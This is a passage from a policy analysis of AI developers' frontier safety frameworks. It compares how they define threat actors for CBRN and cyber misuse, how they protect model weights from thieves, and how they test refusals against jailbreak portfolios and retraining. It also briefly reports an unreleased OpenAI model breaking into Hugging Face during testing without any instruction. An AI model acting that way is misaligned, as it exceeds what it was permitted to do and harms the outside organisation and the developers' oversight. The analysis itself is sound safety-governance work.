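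Naver says it made the change because the same model can pose different risks in different services, and because its services now combine several models, some from other companies. This is a good reason to assess services as well as models, since a shopping agent that can spend money creates a risk of fraud that a translation tool doesn't. The argument is weaker for no longer covering weapons, because instructions for making a toxin are equally useful whichever service they come from, and a user who wants them can look for the service with the fewest restrictions. Naver could argue that the developer of an outside model should check it for such dangers, but that wouldn't cover the models Naver builds itself.

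### Cohere's case against weapons thresholds

Cohere is the only one of these companies to argue explicitly against thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. It prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere sells to businesses and argues that business use carries different risks from a consumer chatbot. Employees work under company rules, and their employer can monitor and dismiss them, which probably deters a lot of casual misuse.

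Cohere's customers are businesses, but some of the people using its models may be members of the public, since Cohere lists customer support and answering questions from "external stakeholders" among the models' uses. It also sells private deployments that run on a customer's own computers, where Cohere can't see the data and has to rely on the customer to watch for misuse. Its client industries include healthcare, manufacturing and energy, whose employees are more likely than most people to have laboratory skills or access to dangerous materials.

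The argument is weaker still for models that anyone can download. Cohere now advertises Command A+, which it calls its "most powerful language model yet", as "available open-source". A person who runs the model at home has no employer to enforce an acceptable-use policy. Cohere's framework dates from February 2025, and its likelihood ratings apply to "enterprise contexts", so they don't measure how likely people are to misuse a downloaded model.

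Cohere's other reason is the quality of the evidence. It argues that research on biological risk overlooks the steps beyond access to information and doesn't systematically compare language models with other tools such as the internet. This complaint was reasonable, but the study by Gupta and colleagues partly answers it by including an internet-only group and covering operational planning. Its mostly negative results partly support Cohere, but the study also shows that researchers can measure these risks, at least on paper.

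How much a model adds to what is already on the internet also depends on who is searching. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio contrasts getting all the information in one answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A virologist wouldn't fail so often, so Cohere's comparison with the internet has to specify who the actor is, just as the thresholds Cohere rejects do.

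Cohere uses what it calls a "bright line" instead of a capability threshold. A new model is ready to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions already launched. The assessor compares two sets of scores without considering the threat actor. Assessors could disagree about what counts as significant. If each new version were two percentage points worse at refusing harmful requests, and Cohere treated every drop as insignificant, the fifth new version would be ten points worse than the original without crossing the line.

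A model could become far more knowledgeable about pathogens without crossing the bright line, which is a weakness xAI's old answer-rate limit also had.

### Later publishers and the new laws

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers on-device AI. It mentions "malicious attacks" alongside privacy and reliability, which suggests that the device's owner is the likely victim. Samsung's *AI Ethics* page links the framework's publication in February 2025 to the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which the company joined at the same summit as the frontier commitments.

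The Chinese research group AI45Lab has published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it by breaking each risk into the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. This structure is promising because it makes the assessor consider both the setting, as NVIDIA does, and the source of the threat, as Magic does. But the term "threat source" doesn't identify the actor precisely, since it could presumably cover an accident or the model itself as well as a person.

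Companies now legally required to write a framework will find little about actors in the rules. The EU's Code of Practice describes the CBRN and cyber risks as lowering barriers for "malicious actors" or increasing the impact they can achieve. Companies following it define their risk tiers by the model's capabilities, so the passages METR quotes don't require them to specify an actor's skill.

The cyberattack clause in California's law depends even less on a threat actor. It defines catastrophic risk to include a model carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The clause doesn't cover a model that coaches a hacker through each step of an attack, because the hacker is supervising.

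The EU code lets companies publish a summary of their framework, with passages removed to protect safeguards or commercial secrets, but they must give the EU's AI Office the full text. The office may therefore see definitions of "novice" or "expert" that the public doesn't. California requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, along with a justification, so a company that replaced "graduate" with "beginner" in a threshold would probably have to explain why.

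### Actor wording by developer

| Developer | Date | Actor words for CBRN | Actor words for cyber | Definition given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | By March 2025 | "non-expert malicious actor"; "expert" (biological only) | "malicious expert actor"; "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" | Three months and $1 million in computing for the undergraduate; none for the others |
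| G42 | 6 February 2025 | "an individual with only introductory biology experience" (biological only) | None | None beyond the phrase itself |
| Cohere | February 2025 | None | Only the label "malicious" | None |
| NVIDIA | August 2025 | None | None | None |
| Naver | 7 July 2026 | None | None | None |

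## Actors named as attackers on the model itself

NVIDIA and Cohere both plan for people who might steal their models, though neither describes anyone who might use the models to build a weapon. METR compared twelve frameworks in March 2025 and found measures to protect model weights in eleven (all but Naver's), but capability thresholds in only nine. Developers also describe attackers when they explain how they test safeguards such as refusals and filters.

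### RAND's scale

Some of the security wording comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024) based on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each level should keep out.

| Level | Attacker | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
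| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups that aren't trying very hard |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions on standard operations | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top cyber institutions on top-priority operations | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

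The scale measures what RAND calls operational capacity, which combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and any access the attacker already has. It also accounts for effort, so the same country can appear at SL4 for its standard operations, of which it can run more than a hundred a year, and at SL5 for the handful it gives top priority. Most misuse thresholds mention skill but not effort. An exception is Magic's, which describes an undergraduate with three months and $1 million.

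A developer can use the scale to work out what it would take to keep out a given attacker, but not which attackers it should worry about. Each company makes that choice in its own safety framework. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the same five grades of attacker to research ideas, likewise calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive".

### Who the weights are protected from

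For models it rates high risk, Microsoft promises security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This is very close to RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). Microsoft says it uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but doesn't specify one. Meta and Amazon don't mention RAND's levels, nor does xAI in its security section.

Microsoft's promise is weaker than it looks because it covers only "most" groups. The groups it leaves out are presumably the most capable, which are also the most likely to try to steal a frontier model.

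Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" for models rated critical but doesn't name an attacker. Its examples of these safeguards include physical limits on how quickly data can leave the network that holds the weights. RAND first lists a similar measure at SL4, so Microsoft probably has states in mind.

xAI promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that sets out which attackers it defends against. Its list names "sophisticated non-state actors", insiders, state-sponsored actors and anyone else xAI can foresee. The term "Security Goal" comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign up to the chapter must define a goal that covers outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers they expect. (The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) sets the 2025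 frameworks of Meta, xAI and others against this requirement.) xAI added state-sponsored actors to the list by name, which is a large change from its earlier "motivated non-state actor".

xAI doesn't rank these attackers or commit to a level of protection against each. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, an American government standard, which RAND includes among its measures for SL3. State-sponsored groups mostly belong at SL4, where RAND recommends a good deal more. xAI may well exceed the standard, but the standard alone would not be enough for the whole list.

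Amazon monitors its employees' access to sensitive material to guard against insider threats. Its intelligence teams are also improving their ability to track "advanced threat actors" who try to get around the security of AI models. Amazon already follows dozens of advanced groups, so the phrase refers to attackers it has observed. It describes its current practices as a baseline for stronger protections that it is still developing, and it does not promise that its security will keep these groups out.

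Meta protects weights from "internal and external threat actors", which covers everyone. For models rated high, it promises access controls and security to prevent theft and tampering, but for models rated critical, it promises to prevent them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". On a literal reading, Meta makes the weaker promise about its most dangerous models. It may only be admitting that no company can rule out theft, but that is equally true of models rated high.

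G42 also grades its protections, including through a set of "Deployment Mitigation Levels". It is one of the eleven companies that METR found had measures to secure model weights.

### Testing the safeguards

When Meta tests its safeguards, it assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" and adjusts the abilities it assumes they have to how it plans to release the model. If people can use the model only through Meta's products or an API, Meta considers attackers who use the best available techniques for bypassing refusals. If it releases the weights or lets customers retrain the model, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behavior through further training.

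This is the clearest description of an actor in Meta's framework. It depends on the access Meta allows people, so Meta doesn't have to guess how skilled they are.

It also makes sense for Meta to assume a more capable attacker here than in its CB 1 threshold, which concerns people of low and moderate skill. Beginners can get around the safeguards by using a method that someone more skilled has posted online.

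In one example of what Meta might require before release, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could help with biological weapons. When testers use attacks from a "typical adversarial attack portfolio", the requirement falls to 40%. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests from someone using a typical attack. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models. It also promises to list the attacks in its reports, which will give readers a clearer idea of the attacker it assumes.

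Amazon wants its safeguards to prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". The word "reliable" is a problem, as it is in Amazon's CBRN threshold, because an attacker may need to get past the safeguards only once.

### Is the security wording more concrete?

It depends on the company.

| Developer | Example of a misuse actor | Actor in the rules on weights | Which is more concrete? |
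|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "medium-skilled actor", e.g. with a STEM education | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" at high; nobody at critical | Weights at high, misuse at critical |
| xAI | "malicious actors" (CBRN) | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors, others | Weights |
| Amazon | Someone with "undergraduate level understanding" of cyber operations | Insiders; "advanced threat actors" | Misuse |
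| Meta | "small cells" of "low or moderate skill actors" | "internal and external threat actors" | Misuse |

Threats described in security terms are easier to test. A company can easily hire professionals who break into computer networks to find weaknesses, but it can't recruit people who make nerve agents for a living. Microsoft plans to have security testers, from outside firms where appropriate, imitate the people who might try to steal a model. A tester can therefore use a phrase like "cybercrime group" to decide whom to imitate, even if it is vague about which groups count.

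Security specialists also have many more real attacks to study. Gupta and colleagues found only 42 past radiological plots for their study of Amazon's thresholds, while Amazon says its systems detect and mitigate millions of cyber threats every day. The profession also has shared standards, and RAND's levels are becoming one of them. The European Commission names the RAND report as an example of guidance that companies can compare their security against. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, assumes that most of the audience has already read the report.

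This advantage is smallest for the most capable attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but they agreed much less about states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

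The categories can also overlap. An employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service is both an insider and a state-sponsored actor. Microsoft's promise for high-risk models seems to cover this person as an insider, but it doesn't cover the service that employs them.

AI will probably make the categories less stable too. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. A criminal group with a good model might then manage what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024. A promise to keep out "most cybercrime groups" would become harder to meet, even with the same wording.

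Companies can also choose not to use the more exact terms available. An earlier version of METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers, called for security that met "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The corresponding passage in the 2025 version asks for security "designed to protect against threat actors", a phrase that could cover almost any attacker.

### A state that steals the weights

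Suppose Microsoft rates a model high risk because it would give a STEM graduate meaningful help in making a known toxin. Microsoft adds refusals and monitoring until the rating falls to medium, and protects the weights from most criminals and insiders. If a foreign intelligence service then steals the weights, it can train away the refusals, and Microsoft can't monitor a copy running on the service's computers. The medium rating no longer applies to the stolen copy.

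These are the actors Microsoft covers at the high level:

| Actor | Misuse thresholds | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| STEM graduate | Yes, for known CBRN threats | Not mentioned |
| Cybercrime group | Only if "low-to-medium skilled" | Yes, in most cases |
| Employee | Only if they fit one of the skill levels | Yes |
| Foreign state | Only if its scientists count as experts working on a novel CBRN threat | Not mentioned |

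Neither column includes a state that wants help with known weapons or ordinary hacking. This omission may seem harmless, because such a state probably has its own weapons scientists and hackers and would gain little from the model.

The bigger danger is that the stolen copy spreads. The state could give it to an armed group it supports, or lose control of it. RAND knows of one or possibly two irreversible leaks of models that were then among the best, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. If a Microsoft model leaked this way, the STEM graduate in Microsoft's threshold could use it without any of the company's safeguards. Those safeguards protect against the graduate only as long as security keeps out everyone who might pass the weights on.

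Microsoft has a practical reason not to promise more. RAND thought in 2024 that SL5, the top level, was not yet possible, and that even SL4 would require significant sacrifices in productivity and convenience. Specialists are still working out the details of SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write a standard for it for data centers. If Microsoft had to keep out every state before releasing a high-risk model, it might never release one. It could reasonably decide to accept the risk of theft by a state, but its framework doesn't state whether it has done so or how that risk affects a model's final rating.

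Meta comes closer to connecting theft with misuse. It can rate a model critical for chemical and biological risk if the model could contribute to an attack before full release, including through "weight exfiltration" (theft of the weights). Meta therefore has to consider what a thief could do with the model. xAI mentions that states might misuse its models for cyberattacks and might steal the weights, but it doesn't say how well it intends to protect the weights from them.

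### When nobody needs to steal the weights

RAND notes that a developer has no reason to guard its own copies of a model's weights once it has published them. Under the European Commission's chapter, the company's security obligations for the model also end on publication. Criminals, former employees and foreign states can all then download the model. The developer also loses most of its ability to monitor what they do with it, a point shared by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department.

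The actors a misuse threshold names are much more important when the developer publishes the model's weights. If the threshold mentions only beginners, a developer that keeps its weights private can still rely on security to keep them from some of the experts and states the threshold leaves out, but a developer that publishes its weights can't.

Read literally, Amazon's framework seems to let the company publish a model's weights only if the model is below every threshold. Once a model reaches a threshold, Amazon must apply security measures that prevent unauthorized access to the weights, which is impossible if anyone can download them. Who counts as a "non-subject matter expert" is therefore especially important for an open model like Ergo.

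Meta deals with open weights more directly. It assumes attackers who can retrain the model, and it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most anyone could get from it. It doesn't specify how much training to assume, although a student with one rented processor and a government with a data center could get very different results.

Open models can also reduce the protection that other companies must give their own models. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company has no security obligations for a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, so the company doesn't have to name any attackers for it. This is sensible up to a point, since few people would bother to steal a model worse than one they can get for free. But as open models improve, more closed models will become exempt, which resembles the risk creep that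 moving baselines allow.

The chapter's security commitment also doesn't specify whether a model must be inferior in every respect. A closed model might be worse than Ergo at programming but much better at virology. If only overall ability counts, its developer might not have to protect it from theft, even though a thief who wanted help with virology would have good reason to steal it.

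## Comparison with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, but they and Google DeepMind don't consistently describe threat actors more exactly than the companies that followed. Anthropic does so for chemical and biological weapons, though Microsoft comes close. For cyberattacks, Amazon's description is the clearest, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a threshold that mentions an attacker.

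### What happened to the old phrases

Developers still use the terms "basic technical backgrounds", "novice" and "low to medium resourced actors", and have mostly changed the wording around them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Before rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic used the same description for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current thresholds don't cover the last two.

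One older phrase has disappeared. In March 2025, according to the update log of Anthropic (2026), the company added a threshold for models that substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". Version 3.4 instead describes "a well-resourced team" trying to develop a novel weapon, and Anthropic explains the term in unusual detail:

- The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities.
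- It lacks one of the small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, for example) whom it would otherwise have to recruit.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.
- The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

The model reaches the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist at every stage from designing the agent to releasing it. Anthropic therefore describes both what the actor already has and what the model must supply, whereas Meta's framework describes only what the model must supply and leaves readers to infer what the actor already has. It is unclear whether Anthropic's description includes governments, because teams that are "realistic for real-world threat actors" could mean a small state's weapons program or a rich cult.

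Less depends on these thresholds than before, because Anthropic now presents them as part of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. Its own plan is to keep its existing protections and extend them to more uses. The safeguards it recommends also refer to threat actors. At the lower threshold, a developer should be able to argue that its model won't make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the higher one, the safeguards should hold against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. For models that can automate AI research, they should also hold against teams backed by leading states and against the developer's own employees, including its CEO.

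OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "high" threshold for models that give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The "critical" threshold covers models that enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, but the table of thresholds doesn't define "expert".

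The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, repeats both descriptions but is more specific about cyberattacks. The older framework's criterion is whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, without specifying whose bottlenecks, while the newer one refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

The two documents also differ in the scale of harm they are meant to prevent. The older one concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer one includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A novice whose weapon could kill 100 people is therefore a central concern of the newer framework but arguably too small a danger to fall under the older one.

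The older framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, partly because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. No human threat actor had asked the model to do this, so a better description of threat actors wouldn't have helped.

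Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of Google DeepMind's policy, still uses "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN weapons, now both for attacks that cause severe harm and for a new, lower level of "significant but not severe" harm. Google is the only one of the seven large developers to describe this actor entirely by resources. Its chapter on misuse gives no budget and sets no skill level. In explaining its choice of security level, Google considers these actors unlikely to threaten the model's weights as seriously as the third of RAND's five grades of attacker, which includes crime syndicates. "Medium" resources therefore probably means less than a well-funded syndicate has.

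### Slot by slot

This is how the seven describe the people who might misuse a model to make CBRN weapons:

| Developer | Skill | Definition of skill | Resources | Group size | Upper-tier actor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "basic technical backgrounds" | "e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees" | "millions of dollars" (upper tier only) | "individuals or groups" | "well-resourced team" with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 (upper tier only) |
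| OpenAI | "novice" | "basic relevant technical background" | None | None | "an expert" | Tools of 2021 (novices only) |
| Google | None | None | "low to medium resourced" | None | None | No generative AI |
| Microsoft | Low, medium, expert | "STEM education" (medium); "PhD level education in related fields" (expert) | None | One | The expert, with a novel threat | Existing tools, which may include open-weight models |
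| Amazon | "non-subject matter expert" | None | None | One | None | Public research and tools |
| Meta | Low, moderate, high | None | "well-resourced", "extensive resources" (upper tiers only) | "small cells"; a group | A high-skilled group with money | No general-purpose AI for listing outcomes; existing AI models in uplift studies |
| xAI | None | None | None | None | None | None, since it has no threshold |

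Anthropic's framework fills every column only when its two tiers are combined. One tier describes a STEM graduate but doesn't state a budget, and the other describes a well-funded team but covers only novel weapons.

The clearest advantage of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks is the baseline against which they measure a model's uplift to threat actors. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. These baselines are nearly the same, and both stay fixed when a competitor releases a new model, whereas the baselines in Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks and in Meta's uplift studies change.

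However, competitors' models can still influence a later decision. Once a Google model reaches a threshold, Google has to decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It may consider whether another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, because in that case Google's release probably adds little risk. This lets risk creep up as it would with a moving baseline, but at a later step. Anthropic can make the same argument, but it must explain the comparison in a published risk report. If the argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report.

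The frameworks also differ in which weapons they cover. Microsoft, Amazon and Google cover all four CBRN categories, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research. Gupta and colleagues tested a model that materially improved only radiological plans, so on that evidence it would have reached none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds.

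The cyber thresholds describe far fewer people:

| Developer | Lower-tier actor | Definition of skill | Upper-tier actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None | No cyber threshold |
| OpenAI | "small organizations" (newer framework only) | None | None |
| Google | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | "low-skilled"; "low-to-medium skilled" | None | "well-resourced and expert actor" |
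| Amazon | "moderately skilled actor" | "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive cyber operations | None |
| Meta | None | None | None |
| xAI | "less sophisticated actors" (no threshold) | None | "state-level adversaries" and well-resourced groups (no threshold) |

### Testing the phrases

This table applies the three questions about precision to each company's main lower-tier phrase for CBRN weapons:

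| Phrase | Clearly fits | Clearly doesn't fit | Can a tester recruit from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "basic technical backgrounds" | An engineering graduate | Someone who left school at sixteen to work in a shop | Yes |
| OpenAI: "novice" | A second-year biology student | A historian | Yes, after deciding what "basic" and "relevant" mean |
| Google: "low to medium resourced" | A student with a part-time job | A major power's weapons program | Not without a budget |
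| Microsoft: "medium-skilled" | A chemistry graduate | A historian | Yes, but the subject could decide the result |
| Amazon: "non-subject matter expert" | A historian | A chemist from a weapons laboratory | Only after adding a definition |
| Meta: "low and moderate skill" | A group of historians | A team of senior virologists | Only at the extremes |
| xAI: "malicious actors" | Anyone with bad intentions | Anyone without them | No |

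The historian fits Amazon's and Meta's phrases but not OpenAI's or Microsoft's, although all four are supposed to describe people who aren't experts.

Anthropic's phrase is almost the same as Microsoft's but adds "undergraduate", which gives testers a level that Microsoft leaves out. Neither specifies a subject. OpenAI requires its novice to have a relevant background but describes the level only as "basic", which could mean a degree or a single course.

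OpenAI's threshold also doesn't specify how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that it could be 0.01% of them or all of them. If two million people (an invented figure) had a basic relevant background, 0.01% would still be 200 people. The same objection applies to Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds, and describing the novice more precisely wouldn't answer it.

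For cyberattacks, only Amazon's phrase passes all three parts of the test. It includes a computer science student who has studied hacking and excludes somebody who has never programmed, and a university could supply the volunteers. Microsoft's phrases work for complete beginners and for the best hackers in the world, but two testers could easily choose different people for the "low-to-medium" band.

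OpenAI's term "small organizations" is unusual because it specifies a kind of group but not a skill level. A five-person ransomware gang fits and a national intelligence agency doesn't, but a gang of 200 is hard to place. A tester could hire a five-person security firm to play the smaller gang, but would have to guess how good at hacking the firm should be.

Google's cyber threshold covers any uplift with high-impact attacks that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. It applies to every actor, so readers can't disagree about who fits, but it doesn't help testers choose volunteers. Meta's cyber thresholds, which are based on the cost and duration of an attack, don't help testers with this either.

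A model reaches OpenAI's critical cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or by planning and carrying out a novel attack from a high-level goal, so the threshold can be applied without specifying a threat actor. It is the only one of these thresholds with a well-documented public test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September, after further tests, that it had. Evaluators didn't have to decide how skilled a criminal would be, because the model could do the work without a person guiding each step. The high threshold, which OpenAI had assigned to earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to apply without specifying an actor.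 A lone criminal may lack skill and an intelligence agency may lack staff, so the same model could remove a bottleneck for only one of them.

### Three people who might misuse a model

Suppose three actors want a model's help:

- A woman with a bachelor's degree in biology, an ordinary income and no laboratory experience, who works alone on a known biological weapon.
- Four people with $2 million and no scientific education beyond school, who want the same weapon.
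- A self-taught criminal who makes a living by breaking into poorly defended companies but has never discovered a new software flaw.

| Developer | Biology graduate | Rich non-scientists | Criminal hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In: "undergraduate STEM degrees" | Out: no "basic technical backgrounds" | Out: no cyber threshold |
| OpenAI | In: "basic relevant technical background" | Out: the same words | In under the older framework, which excludes nobody; undecidable under the newer one: "small organizations" |
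| Google | In: "low to medium resourced" | Undecidable: the same words | In: the threshold excludes nobody |
| Microsoft | In, at high: "STEM education" | In, at critical: "low-skilled actor" | Undecidable: "low-to-medium skilled" |
| Amazon | Undecidable: "non-subject matter expert" | In: the same words | In: "moderately skilled actor" |
| Meta | Undecidable: "small cells", "moderate skill" | In: "small cells" of "low and moderate skill actors" | In: the threshold excludes nobody |
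| xAI | In, but with no threshold: "malicious actors" | In, but with no threshold: the same words | In, but with no threshold: "independent malicious actors" |

The graduate is the easiest case. Google includes her because she isn't rich, regardless of her degree, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft include her because of her degree. None of them mentions laboratory experience, so a classmate with three years in a virology laboratory might fit the same phrases, even though the classmate would probably need much less help.

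The lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover the rich non-scientists. This usually won't matter, because a model that can guide them will probably have helped a graduate first, but it could matter when success depends on money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a graduate's chance of success only from 2% to 5% because she can't afford the equipment, but raises the rich group's chance from zero to 30% because they can. A trial with unfunded graduates would measure the increase of 3 percentage points and miss the increase of 30. Testers could avoid this by giving the graduates a budget, as Anthropic's policy specified in early 2025.

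The group's classification can also change as it hires people. If the four add a biology graduate, they become a group with some technical background, which Anthropic's lower threshold arguably covers. Adding people with doctorates would bring them close to the "well-resourced team", but only if they wanted a novel weapon.

Amazon's results would change completely if it adopted Gupta and colleagues' more precise definition of a non-expert. That definition would exclude the graduate as too skilled for the biological group and the four non-scientists as not skilled enough.

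Microsoft's framework is hard to apply to the hacker because his skill may be above "low-to-medium" but is certainly below "expert", and no cyber threshold covers the people in between. Amazon's phrase fits him well, although years of crime may have taught him more than an undergraduate knows. Under OpenAI's newer framework, his classification could depend on whether he has a partner.

Most of the more exact descriptions of threat actors miss a dangerous person, the lone microbiologist with a known virus. Meta leaves her out, and Microsoft covers her only at its medium level. She also seems too skilled for Amazon's threshold and Anthropic's lower one, and OpenAI's newer framework puts models that lower "barriers to experts" in its lowest tier. Google's phrase is the least useful for choosing volunteers, but it covers her if she has little money, since it doesn't depend on what she knows.

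### The consensus on "non-expert uplift"

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found a consensus on "non-expert uplift" for biological weapons. Its finding covers all of the seven developers except xAI. The main descriptions of lower-tier actors have not changed since then, except possibly Google's, so the current texts are a fair test of the finding.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all pair less skilled people with known weapons and more skilled people with novel ones, though Meta also has a row for experts with known agents. These companies worry less about experts making weapons that experts can already make. Amazon includes only the pairing of non-experts with known weapons.

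There is much less agreement on who counts as a non-expert. Of the six members, only Microsoft clearly includes both the biology graduate and the rich non-scientists, and it puts them at different risk levels. Anthropic and OpenAI include the graduate but exclude the rich non-scientists. Amazon and Meta include the rich non-scientists but leave it unclear whether the graduate counts. Google's threshold isn't about expertise, so calling it "non-expert uplift" assumes that people with little money also have little training, but most doctoral students have little money and a lot of training.

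The companies also differ on what the non-expert has to achieve. In OpenAI's framework, the novice only has to "create" the threat. Anthropic's requires the actor to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it, and Amazon's requires the actor to "reliably produce and deploy" it. A model that helps a biology graduate make a toxin she can't release could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's or Amazon's.

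Google counts "additional expected harm", which depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose 1,000 poorly funded people try, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% (these figures are also invented). The expected number of successful attacks rises from one to five. Each person still fails 99.5% of the time, so the model is far below Amazon's threshold, but it could well have reached Google's. For this calculation, Google needs to estimate how many low- and medium-resourced people might attempt an attack, which depends on the upper limit of "medium".

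The Forum is right that its members share a concern, but their thresholds are more than slight variations on one idea. The same test results could put a model over one company's threshold and under another's, even if both companies interpreted the results honestly.

### The developers in order

Anthropic's wording on CBRN weapons is the most precise. It gives an education level for the lower actor, and describes the upper one by its money, training and missing specialist. Microsoft's wording is second. Its medium-skilled actor is slightly vaguer than Anthropic's STEM graduate and it doesn't define its low-skilled actor, but "PhD level education in related fields" is the clearest description of an individual expert in any of the seven frameworks. OpenAI's is third because it defines the novice only loosely and doesn't define the expert.

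Amazon and Meta are hard to rank against each other. Each leaves the important boundary undefined, although Meta says more about groups. Google ranks next because it gives testers neither a skill level nor a budget, and xAI ranks last. If Amazon moved Gupta and colleagues' definition into its framework, it would rank first for precision, even though that definition leaves some people out.

The order for cyberattacks is quite different. Amazon is first because it is the only company that defines an attacker's skill. Microsoft is second because it distinguishes several levels of skill without defining them, and OpenAI's newer framework is third. Anthropic, Google and Meta are unranked because they don't describe the attacker in their cyberattack thresholds.

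For CBRN weapons, Meta covers more kinds of actor than the others by combining three skill levels with different group sizes and amounts of money, but it defines none of them. It doesn't specify any kind of actor for cyberattacks. xAI is the least specific about who might build a weapon, but it mentions more kinds of hacker than any of the other six, from independent criminals to states. Which kind of hacker is involved doesn't affect what xAI has to do.

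## Whether more exact actor wording would improve the thresholds

Anthropic gives the most exact description of threat actors for chemical and biological weapons, and Amazon does for cyberattacks. This precision helps only if it affects how companies test their models or which models get extra safeguards.

### What exact wording makes possible

Outsiders can't check whether a company kept to a threshold if they don't know whom it refers to. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that vague terms let thresholds keep shifting as models improve. They also object that a threshold may cover automated attacks on well-defended targets without specifying whether a novice or an expert is using the model. Testers could then leave out experts and underestimate the risk.

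Jackson and colleagues' summary of the cyber thresholds shows how easily readers can disagree. It lists Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as concerned with highly skilled attackers. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reported that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use a model. Both reports reproduce the same thresholds for these three companies. Microsoft's mentions an expert, but Meta's and Google DeepMind's don't mention any actor. Jackson and colleagues may have been thinking of Meta's requirement that the model perform like "a professional cyber expert", but that phrase describes the model, not its user.

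These disagreements could lead to fines. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If Amazon released a model, without extra safeguards, that let biology graduates reliably make and use a weapon, whether it had broken its framework would depend on whether a biology graduate is a "non-subject matter expert". The fines also give companies a reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable.

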